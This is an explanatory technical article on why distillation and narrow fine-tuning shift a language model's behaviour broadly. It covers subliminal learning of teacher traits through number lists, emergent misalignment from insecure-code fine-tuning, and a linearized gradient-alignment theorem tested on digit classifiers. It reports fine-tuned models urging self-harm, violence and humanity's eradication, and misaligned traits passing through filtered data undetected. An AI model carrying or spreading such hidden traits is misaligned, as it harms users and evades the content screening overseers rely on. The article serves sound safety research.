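# Why imitating a teacher on narrow data can shift a model's behaviour broadly toward that teacher

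## Two findings that need explaining: traits carried by unrelated data, and broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Knowledge distillation, or imitation training, is a machine learning method in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually sees the teacher's outputs on a limited range of inputs, but its behaviour can change well outside that range. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student could acquire its teacher's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the teacher had generated, an effect known as subliminal learning (published in *Nature* in 2026). Also in 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that a chat model trained only on insecure computer code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with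 what a model's developers intend. In both cases, the question is why training on one kind of input changes a model's behaviour on another.

### How training changes a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as digits. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

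$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. To write text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat models also accept a system prompt, which contains instructions that come before the user's message.

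Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For text the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

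$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The same weights produce the answer to every input, so a step that reduces the error on one input will generally change the answers to others too.

The optimizer is the rule for taking steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, because computing it over a whole dataset takes too long. Adam, a common choice for language models, also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 10 and another 0.1. SGD moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by almost the same amount, because the rescaling leaves only the sign of each gradient. A weak signal spread over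 many weights may therefore have different effects under the two optimizers.

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights, which sit in large rectangular tables (matrices), and trains a small addition to each:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W_0$ is the frozen matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, whereas $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 together hold 65,536. However, the update can change the matrix in at most $r$ independent directions.

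Imitation can be soft or hard. A soft student matches the teacher's full probabilities for the next token, and a hard student sees only text that the teacher has written. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, set out how the two relate. Write $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities at some point in a text and $p_S$ for the student's. The average hard loss over the tokens $a$ that the teacher might write is

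$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_T}\left[-\log p_S(a)\right] = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

The entropy $H(p_T)$ measures how unpredictable the teacher is and does not depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities and is zero only when they agree. With unlimited text, hard imitation therefore has the same goal as soft imitation with this divergence, although Wang and colleagues note that the two can produce different students when data is finite. Training on plain text from a teacher thus pulls the student toward all of the teacher's probabilities on those prompts, including slight preferences among digits that no reader would notice.

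### Traits that travel through lists of numbers

In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the teacher and the student both derive from the same ordinary chat model. Several groups have since repeated the experiment, most often with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights.

In the standard version of the experiment, the teacher first gets its trait from a system prompt, with its weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a prompt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that opens with "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested such prompts with four animals in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Qwen named the animal in its prompt 98% of the time on average, compared with 5% under its default prompt. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that had acquired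 their trait through fine-tuning.

Next the teacher writes about something else. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a teacher with a prompt about owls. The request lists the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more, of at most three digits each. The teacher's continuation begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers then discard every completion that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter check, in which a separate language model flagged any list with a conceivable link to cats. That model's instructions mentioned the number 9 (for nine lives) and the sequence 99, 97, 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code for letters. After filtering, a typical dataset has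 10,000 lists.

The student starts as a fresh copy of the original model, without the prompt about cats or owls, and trains on the filtered lists by hard imitation. No animal appears in its training data. The researchers then ask it some fifty questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and count how often it names the teacher's animal.

The change can be large, but its size depends strongly on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher with a cat prompt. A student trained with a rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, while one trained with full fine-tuning did so 3% of the time. Direct questions can also fail to reveal much of the effect. Many of the students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked for one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests, such as one for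 a short story.

Students also pick up traits other than favourite animals. Blank and colleagues prompted a teacher to act as a pirate, and the student trained on its numbers introduced itself as Captain Jack of the Black Pearl. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can also pass to a student through unrelated text. A teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, then answered general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. A student trained on these answers improved its letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8% correct, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. Cloud and colleagues showed that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. This is the main safety concern, because screening the training text for harmful content would not catch it.

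However, the effect is uneven. Cloud and colleagues obtained it reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues obtained it in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues also obtained it for eagles, owls and wolves by raising the LoRA rank, but never for dolphins. They saw no transfer in Meta's Llama 3.1, although Blank and colleagues did. Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student begin from the same weights.

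The prompt that produced the number lists leaves a statistical trace in the digits. Hu and colleagues measured the average loss of the unmodified Qwen model on lists it had not trained on. The loss was 0.52 under the default prompt and 0.41 under the animal prompt that had produced the lists. A student can therefore lower its loss by learning this trace, but an explanation must also show why the student picks up the preference for an animal.

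### Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad examples

Betley and colleagues used no teacher model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a fixed set of about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and does not mention them, then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in some answers the model suggested that users electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity.

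To count misaligned answers, Betley and colleagues used another copy of GPT-4o as a judge to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, a threshold meant to exclude garbled text. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the resulting rates were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how widely the behaviour spreads, because nobody picked those questions for their results. Such rates still depend on the judge and the thresholds as well as the model, so comparing them across studies is risky.

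As a control in the original experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security course. A model trained on this educational version showed little of the broad misalignment. The code in the two datasets is nearly identical, so flawed code alone does not seem to be enough to cause it, and the apparent purpose of the code must matter in some way.

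Other groups have used ordinary, secure code as the comparison. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, each fine-tuned once on insecure code and once on secure code. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a replication on GPT-4o in which misalignment rose on all six tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on deception. The same paper cites an earlier result of 0% misalignment for Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, so susceptibility seems to vary a good deal between models. The effect also doesn't require code. Domingues and colleagues list studies that produced it with incorrect advice in many fields, and even with a rank-1 LoRA.

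The educational control has proved fragile in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on each of Betley and colleagues' two code datasets and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is, if anything, the opposite of the expected order. These rates are low enough for the judge's quirks to matter, and Nadaf prefers a finer measure based on the probabilities of fixed answers. Still, the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o does not automatically carry over to other models.

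### One question, two situations

Neither experiment trains the model on the questions that reveal the change, so its answers to them change only as a side effect of fitting other data. The experiments differ in where the training text comes from. In subliminal learning, a teacher generates it, and the teacher is the student's own starting model with a modification, such as a system prompt or a round of fine-tuning. The student therefore has a definite target to approach, and we can ask whether it also comes to resemble the teacher on other inputs. Cloud and colleagues' theorem about a single gradient step depends on this relationship between the two models.

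The insecure-code experiment uses a fixed dataset and has no teacher derived from the student's own starting model, so its result cannot be explained by the student taking over such a teacher's other habits. But the code has a meaning that the number lists lack, and a programmer who read it might well conclude that its author was careless or malicious. Readable content of that sort cannot explain the result of the number experiment. One mechanism may still underlie both results, but this needs an argument.

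Researchers have not agreed on an explanation of either effect. For emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each theory comes from a different combination of code, data, models and training methods, so that the theories have rarely met on common ground. Four accounts are the main candidates:

- The linear account, which Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, put to the test on small digit classifiers, holds that a short step toward the teacher on the training inputs also tends to reduce a loss that measures the trait, because the gradients of the two losses point partly the same way.
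- The single-direction account, due to Blank and colleagues, holds that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the numbers that the model computes internally on the way to its answer, and that the student learns a similar vector.
- The data account looks for the signal in particular outputs, either in number tokens whose probabilities rise together with that of the animal's name or in the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.
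- The persona account holds that narrow bad data changes the kind of author that the model imitates, and that the change shows up everywhere because the model draws on the same internal representation of an author whatever the subject.

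## The linear account: why a step toward the teacher on one input moves other behaviour too

Although a neural network's outputs depend on its weights in a complicated way, each output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights over a short stretch of training. We can therefore calculate how training on one input affects the answer to another. Cloud, Le and colleagues state a theorem of this kind about imitation training in *Subliminal Learning*. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. The proof takes only a few lines, but "toward the teacher" has a narrower meaning in the theorem than it may seem.

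### The linearized model

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared start and $f(x;\theta)$ the list of logits that the model computes for input $x$. Each logit has its own gradient, just as the loss does. Stacking these gradients gives a table $J(x)$, the Jacobian, with one row for each logit and one column for each weight. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the logits change by about $J(x)\delta$:

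$$f(x;\theta_0+\delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\delta$$

The linearized model treats this approximation as exact. A function of one weight shows how the error can grow with the size of the weight change. Suppose the output is $\theta^2$ and the weight $\theta$ starts at 3, where the slope is 6. If the weight rises by 0.1, the linear prediction is a rise of 0.6 and the true rise is 0.61. If it rises by 1, the prediction is 6 and the true rise is 7.

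*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) separates two conditions that training must meet for the linear account to hold. Each step must change the outputs in proportion to the change in the weights, and the gradients must stay about the same as they were before training. A long run of tiny steps can meet the first condition and still violate the second, because small changes in the gradients can add up to a large one. Only experiments can show whether the fine-tuning of a real language model meets both conditions.

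### One step toward the teacher

The argument uses the inner product of two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If each list is treated as a direction, the inner product is positive when the two point partly the same way, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when they point partly opposite ways.

Suppose the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + D$, so that $D$ is everything that distinguishes it from the student. The student trains on $n$ inputs and its loss is the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's:

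$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| f(x_i;\theta) - f(x_i;\theta_0+D) \right\|^2$$

In the linearized model, the teacher's logits on $x_i$ differ from the student's by $J(x_i)D$. Multiplying by $J(x_i)^\top$, the same table with rows and columns swapped, turns this difference in outputs into a direction in the weights. The gradient at the start is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta_0) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i)\,D = -G D$$

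where $G$ is the average of $J(x_i)^\top J(x_i)$ over the training inputs. One step of gradient descent moves the student by $\delta = \eta G D$, and its inner product with $D$ is

$$D^\top \delta = \eta\, D^\top G D = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| J(x_i) D \right\|^2 \ge 0$$

Every term in the sum is a squared length, so the total cannot be negative. It is zero only if $J(x_i)D$ is zero for every training input, meaning that the teacher's weight change does not affect its outputs on the training data to first order. The student then has nothing to learn. Otherwise, the student's step points partly toward the teacher, and a small enough step brings its weights closer to the teacher's.

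The sign does not depend on the training inputs, so they can be lists of numbers, program code or random noise. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) obtain the same result for students trained only on noise. But the inputs affect the size of the step, because some expose more of $D$ than others.

The proof depends on the shared start because it ensures that the difference in outputs comes entirely from $D$ and that the same Jacobian appears on both sides of the product $J^\top J$, which produces the squares. If the student's Jacobian differs from the teacher's, the product loses this symmetric form. Brockers and colleagues work through a case where the student has the teacher's starting weights except for random errors in the output layer it trains through. If the errors are large enough, the inner product can become negative.

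### From weights to behaviour

A change in weights is not yet a change in behaviour. The theorem makes the connection through the loss that produced the teacher. Suppose the teacher took one gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on a loss $L_T$, so that $D = -\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. In an illustration that one of the theorem's authors gave, $L_T$ is the loss on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl." The student never sees this sentence, but its own loss on it changes, to first order, by

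$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top \delta = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} D^\top \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, D^\top G D \le 0$$

To first order, the student's loss on the owl sentence therefore cannot rise, even if its training data is all numbers. The gradients of the imitation loss and of the loss that measures the trait have a non-negative inner product, a property called gradient alignment.

The first-order approximation leaves out curvature. Kitkana and Arora write out the next term in the expansion of the trait loss, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the slopes change. Halving the step halves the first-order gain but divides the curvature term by four, so if $D^\top GD$ is positive, a small enough step will reduce the actual loss.

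The guarantee applies to the teacher's loss as a whole. If the teacher trained on a thousand sentences, then to first order the student's average loss over them cannot rise, but its loss on any one of them may. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) isolate this effect in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* by following a single test example. The part of the teacher's change that came from that example pushes the student toward lower loss on it, while the parts that came from other examples can push that loss up or down.

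### Soft targets and sampled text

Language models do not usually train on squared differences between logits. With soft imitation, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits is $p_S - p_T$, the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. For a small $D$, the difference between the two sets of probabilities at the shared start is

$$p_T - p_S \approx C(x)\,J(x)\,D, \qquad C(x) = \mathrm{diag}(p_S) - p_S\,p_S^\top$$

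The matrix $C(x)$ appears because the softmax turns changes in logits into changes in probability. For any list $v$ with one number per token, $v^\top C(x) v$ is the variance of $v$ when a token is drawn from $p_S$, so it is never negative. The earlier proof therefore still holds, with $G$ now the average of $J(x_i)^\top C(x_i) J(x_i)$.

In hard imitation, if the teacher wrote token $a$, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p_S - e_a$, where $e_a$ is a vector with a 1 for token $a$ and 0 for all others. Over many draws from the teacher, $e_a$ averages to $p_T$, so sampled text gives the same gradient on average as soft targets, but with random noise.

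The noise can be large. Suppose the teacher gives some digit a probability of 0.11 and the student gives it 0.10. Soft targets push the digit's logit up by 0.01. With sampled text, the push is 0.90 upward in the 11% of cases where the teacher writes that digit and 0.10 downward in the rest. The average push is still 0.01, but the standard deviation is about 0.31. It takes roughly 1,000 samples to bring the typical error in the average down to 0.01, the size of the signal. A typical dataset of number lists contains up to 300,000 digits, so even a slight preference can leave a usable signal if it recurs in many lists.

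Once the researchers filter out some of the teacher's completions, the average of the remaining tokens need not equal $p_T$. The theorem covers only the teacher's unmodified outputs, as one of its authors pointed out.

### The tangent kernel

The same calculation can be done one pair of inputs at a time. The tangent kernel of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$K(x,x') = J(x)\,J(x')^\top$$

For a model with one output, $K(x,x')$ is the inner product of the output's gradients on the two inputs. If the student takes a step on $x'$, where the teacher's output is higher by $e$, the student's output on $x$ changes by $\eta K(x,x')\,e$. When the gradients are orthogonal, the step on $x'$ doesn't change the output on $x$. With many logits, $K(x,x')$ is a table with one entry for each pair of logits. One entry might describe how raising the logit of a digit in a list affects the logit of "owl" in an answer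 about animals.

The kernel also gives a more intuitive proof of the theorem, which Li and colleagues develop for classifiers with auxiliary outputs. For example, suppose a model has one output for a question about animals and one for a request for numbers, the kernel between the two inputs is 0.1, and the learning rates are 1. The teacher takes a step that pushes up its output on the animal question with a strength of 1, which also raises its output on the number request by 0.1. When the student imitates that rise, its own output on the animal question rises by 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

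If the kernel is −0.1 instead, the teacher's output on the number request falls by 0.1. When the student imitates that fall, its answer to the animal question changes by −0.1 × −0.1, which is again a rise of 0.01. The change is multiplied by the same kernel twice, once from animals to numbers in the teacher and once back in the student, so a negative sign cancels. Squaring also makes a small kernel smaller, which is why the transfer from a single example can be very weak.

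Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, such as the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used, applies the kernel only once. Training toward bad code therefore moves the answer to an unrelated question in the same direction if the kernel between the coding request and the question is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The linear account can still describe emergent misalignment, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the answers to get worse rather than better, because that depends on the particular model's gradients.

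### Training until the student matches the teacher

In the linearized model it is possible to follow training beyond the first step. Each step multiplies the remaining difference between teacher and student by $I - \eta G$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. After $t$ steps the student has moved by

$$\delta_t = \left[\,I - (I-\eta G)^t\,\right] D$$

We can write $D$ as a sum of components along the eigenvectors of $G$, the directions that $G$ only stretches. In a direction that $G$ stretches by a factor $\lambda$, the student has recovered a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of the teacher's change after $t$ steps. Ten steps recover 65% of the change if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 1% if it is 0.001. Directions in which $\lambda$ is zero have no effect on the training outputs, and the student never moves along them.

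With a small enough learning rate, all these fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the inner product of $\delta_t$ with $D$ never becomes negative. The guarantee therefore holds for every step in a fully linear model. For a real network, it is restricted to one step because the gradients change during training. Kitkana and Arora note that the theorem does not ensure alignment at the student's later weights, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) also describes it as a local result.

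If training continues until the student matches the teacher on all the training inputs, the student ends at

$$\delta_\infty = P D$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the span of the training gradients, which is the set of all weight changes you can make by adding multiples of those gradients. The projection of $D$ is the point in that set closest to $D$.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved this for linear classifiers with two classes. Their student starts with all weights at zero and trains on the teacher's soft labels. If the inputs have $d$ features and there are at least $d$ training examples, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer examples, it ends at the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the data. The proof uses cross-entropy loss, so the result does not depend on squared error. *Capacity-Dependent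 Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) covers a student that starts from other weights. That student ends at its initial weights plus the projection, onto the span of the data, of the teacher's weights minus its initial weights. Its weights therefore stay the same in every direction orthogonal to the data.

The tangent kernel gives the student's final output on any new input $x$ without reference to individual weights. Write $X$ for all the training inputs together. Then

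$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left[\,f_T(X) - f_0(X)\,\right]$$

where $f_0$ is the model at the start and $f_T$ is the teacher. This is the formula for kernel regression, a standard method of prediction from similarity to known examples, and *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) states the equivalence for linearized training that runs to the end. The bracket contains the changes that the student has to learn. The inverse of $K(X,X)$ corrects for overlap among the training examples, so that the student does not count the same lesson twice, and $K(x,X)$ carries the result over to the new input. If no inverse exists because some training gradients duplicate others, a generalized inverse takes its place. Substituting $J(X)D$ for the bracket gives $J(x)PD$, the same answer as before.

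The squared length of the student's total weight change has a similar form, $\Delta^\top K(X,X)^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta = f_T(X) - f_0(X)$. *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes how this quantity enters bounds on a student's error in linearized networks. The quantity is small when inputs with similar gradients have similar targets. Imitating a nearby teacher requires only a small weight change, because the student never has to move farther than the length of $D$.

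More training data does not always help the student recover more of the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen calculated the projection for a small image classifier with 3,240 weights, whose teacher had learned to confuse two kinds of clothing. The student was to match only the teacher's ten digit outputs on each of 5,000 images of handwritten digits. Although this gave 50,000 numbers to match, about fifteen for every weight, the projection had on average only 56% of the length of the teacher's change. Some weights, for instance, feed only the clothing outputs, so adding more digit images cannot help the student recover the teacher's changes to them.

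### Closer in weights, farther apart in behaviour

The student ends at the projection of $D$ rather than at $D$ itself, so it can differ from the teacher on inputs outside the training data. For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, the gradient on its only training input is (1, 1), and the teacher's weight change $D$ is (1, 0). This change raises the teacher's output on the training input by 1.

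One step moves the student by $\eta$ times (1, 1). The inner product of this step with $D$ is $\eta$, which is positive, as the theorem requires. If training continues, the student stops at (0.5, 0.5), where its output on the training input exactly matches the teacher's. At that point, the distance between the student's and teacher's weights has fallen from 1 to about 0.71.

We can test the student's behaviour on other inputs, called probes. A model's output on a probe changes by the inner product of that output's gradient with the change in weights.

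| Gradient on the probe | Change in the teacher | Change in the student |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +0.5 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | +1 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +0.5 |

On the probe with gradient (1, −2), the student moves away from the teacher, and the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.5 even though their weights are now closer. On the probe with gradient (1, 0), the student moves halfway to the teacher. On the probe with gradient (0, 1), the student acquires a change that the teacher does not have.

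The theorem's guarantee applies only to the first row. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on its own loss, that loss falls in the direction (1, 0), and the student's movement has a positive component in this direction. The theorem does not guarantee that the student moves toward the teacher on every behaviour where the teacher differs from the original model.

If the gradients on the probes pointed in random directions, the student would move opposite to the teacher on a quarter of them, because the angle between the two weight changes is 45 degrees out of a possible 180. A student that recovers less of $D$ would move opposite to the teacher more often. If the cosine of the angle is 0.1, the angle is about 84 degrees, and the student moves the wrong way on 47% of random probes. Gradients in a real model are far from random, so these figures are only a baseline, but they show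 that we can infer little about behaviour in general from the sign of one inner product.

A similar ambiguity can arise in practice. A reader commenting on the post by Cloud and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 nano on numbers from a teacher that liked owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did, but it also named the owl as its least favourite about 1% of the time, which the original model practically never did. The reader could not tell whether the student had acquired a liking for owls or only a tendency to write the word. Either would reduce the loss on a sentence that ends in "owl".

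### How many weak overlaps add up

The kernel between two unrelated inputs may be very small, but a large dataset can still change behaviour broadly if all its examples push in the same direction.

Suppose every gradient has length 1 and consists of a component of 0.1 along a direction common to all inputs and a component of about 0.995 in a direction of its own. The cosine between any two gradients is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Let the model train on $n$ examples, each of which calls for the output to rise by 1. By symmetry, the final weight change contains the same multiple $\alpha$ of every training gradient. A training output rises by $\alpha$ from its own gradient and by $0.01\alpha$ from each of the $n-1$ others, and the total has to equal 1. A new input receives only the $n$ small contributions, so its output rises by

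$$\frac{0.01\,n}{1+0.01\,(n-1)}$$

With one training example, the new output moves 1% as far as the training output. With 10 examples it moves 9% as far, with 100 it moves 50% as far, and with 6,000, about the number in Betley and colleagues' dataset of insecure code, it moves 98% as far. In this symmetrical case, these ratios are the same at every step of training.

Gradient descent from the starting weights finds the shortest weight change that fits the data. Fitting each example through its own direction adds about 1 per example to the squared length of the change. Moving by 10 along the common direction raises every output by 1 and adds 100 to the squared length, however many examples there are. The two totals are equal at about 100 examples. With more examples than that, the common direction gives the shorter change, so most of the change is along it. Because all inputs share that direction,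 the output on the new input changes too.

This result assumes that the new input resembles the training examples as much as they resemble one another. Coding requests probably have more in common with each other than with a question about someone's three wishes. If the cosine is 0.1 within the training set but 0.01 between training examples and the new input, the new output moves 5% as far as the targets with 10 examples, 9% with 100 and only 10% with 6,000. More data cannot raise this above 10%, the ratio of the two cosines. A small average overlap between code and other topics therefore doesn't show whether the effects of training on code will spread, unless we also know the overlap within the code.

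Adding counterexamples, which are inputs on which the output should stay as it was, reduces the spread. The size of the reduction again depends on what the training examples have in common. In the table below, the target for the 6,000 original examples is still a rise of 1. In the middle column, all inputs share only the one common direction. In the right-hand column, the original examples also have a component of 0.1 along a second direction, which the counterexamples and the new input lack. This second direction might correspond to weights that matter only when the model writes code.

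| Counterexamples added | Change on a new input, one common direction | Change on a new input, with a second direction for the original examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 600 | 90% | 12% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 2% |

If the model can adjust only the common direction, it has to compromise between the two kinds of example, and equal numbers of each cut the change on the new input in half. If the counterexamples instead required the output to fall by 1, equal numbers would cancel that change completely. When a second direction distinguishes the two kinds of example, the model can fit the original examples mainly through that direction, and relatively few counterexamples are enough to keep the change from spreading to other inputs.

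### How much the theorem explains

The usual experiments with language models do not meet the theorem's conditions. Training takes many steps on sampled and filtered text. The optimizer is usually Adam, whose rescaling breaks the symmetry used in the proof. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning with Adam but not with plain SGD, even at a similarly low training loss.

The theorem does not apply when the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, because the teacher then has the same weights as the student and $D$ is zero. We can still use the kernel regression formula, since it needs only the outputs that the student is to match. To recover the theorem's guarantee, however, we have to assume that some change of weights would have had the same effect as the prompt, both on the number lists and on the questions about animals. This may be roughly true, but it is an additional claim about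 how prompts work.

A critic in the discussion under Cloud and colleagues' post found the theorem unsatisfying even where its conditions hold. It shows that the student moves toward the teacher, the critic wrote, "which, of course it is." The experiments are surprising because a student trained on the teacher's numbers picks up its preference for owls, and the theorem allows the student's movement to be almost orthogonal to anything that concerns owls. Someone who knew only the theorem could reasonably have expected no visible effect.

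One of the authors defended the theorem by arguing that it rules out half of the possible outcomes, which is unusual in a system this complex. The author compared it to a proof that a butterfly's wingbeat never makes a hurricane less likely, which would be remarkable even if the effect were tiny. The author also argued that the result is not obvious, because one could imagine a student that imitates a teacher on one set of inputs and drifts away from it on another. As an informal check, the author asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 whether such a student could end up farther from its teacher on other inputs, and both answered that it could.

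When another reader asked whether this made both models wrong, the author basically agreed, but added that closeness here must be measured by the loss that produced the teacher. This qualification matters because the two models were asked about any other inputs, and their answer to that general question was right, as the probe with gradient (1, −2) shows.

The author conceded the critic's main point: "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results." The author also noted that the proof gives an amount as well as a sign, in terms of inner products between the gradients of teacher and student on the training data. In the notation used here, this amount is $\eta D^\top GD/\varepsilon$, and anyone with access to both models can measure it. The theorem holds whether the amount is close to zero or large, but only a large amount would help explain why the student names the owl.

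## Tests of the linear account on digit classifiers

The theorem expresses the amount of transfer in terms of gradients, which take a lot of computation to track in a language model with billions of weights. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, researchers can compute them at every training step and repeat the experiment a hundred times. Cloud and colleagues included such a classifier in their original study, and the most direct tests of the linear account use variants of it.

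### Learning digits from noise

The digits come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. In Kitkana and Arora's version of the experiment, an image enters the network as 784 brightness values and passes through two hidden layers of 256 units each. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces a negative result with zero. The network has 13 outputs. Ten are class outputs, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose output is highest. The other three are auxiliary outputs, which have no assigned meaning.

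The teacher learns from 50,000 labelled images, using only its class outputs. The weights leading into the auxiliary outputs stay at their random starting values, but the auxiliary outputs still change because they share hidden layers with the class outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the softmax probabilities of the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training includes no digit images, labels or class outputs from the teacher.

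The researchers then show the student real digits and read its class outputs. Guessing would give about 10% correct. The trait here is the ability to classify digits, measured by the ordinary classification loss on held-out images.

This set-up matches the theorem more closely than the experiments with number lists do. The teacher's weights change, the two models share a start, and the student sees full probabilities rather than sampled text. It still departs from the theorem because the student takes about 300 steps instead of one, and because Kitkana and Arora trained it with Adam.

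### Weak but persistent alignment

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, the students classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly, with individual runs ranging from 26.3% to 76.0%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the imitation loss on the current batch of noise with the gradient of the trait loss on 10,000 held-out digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps. The theorem guarantees this sign only at the shared starting point, so that it usually stayed positive afterward is an empirical finding. The negative steps could come from random variation between batches or from changes in the gradients during training, but the measurement cannot distinguish between these causes.

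The two gradients were very weakly aligned. Their mean cosine was 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees, so nearly all of the student's movement was irrelevant to digits. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space of that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, equally likely to be positive or negative. Still, the trait loss fell fastest early in training, when the alignment was highest.

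To find out whether such a slight alignment causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the imitation loss and $t$ the gradient of the trait loss. Whenever their inner product was positive, the student trained on

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

which is the part of $g$ at right angles to $t$. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, the level of guessing, while the imitation loss followed a curve that looked the same as before.

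The geometry predicts the second result. If $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, the projection multiplies the first-order progress on the imitation loss by $\sin^2\phi$. With a cosine of 0.0075, the projection reduces progress by less than 0.01% per step. The student can therefore match its teacher on noise almost equally well whether or not it learns to classify digits.

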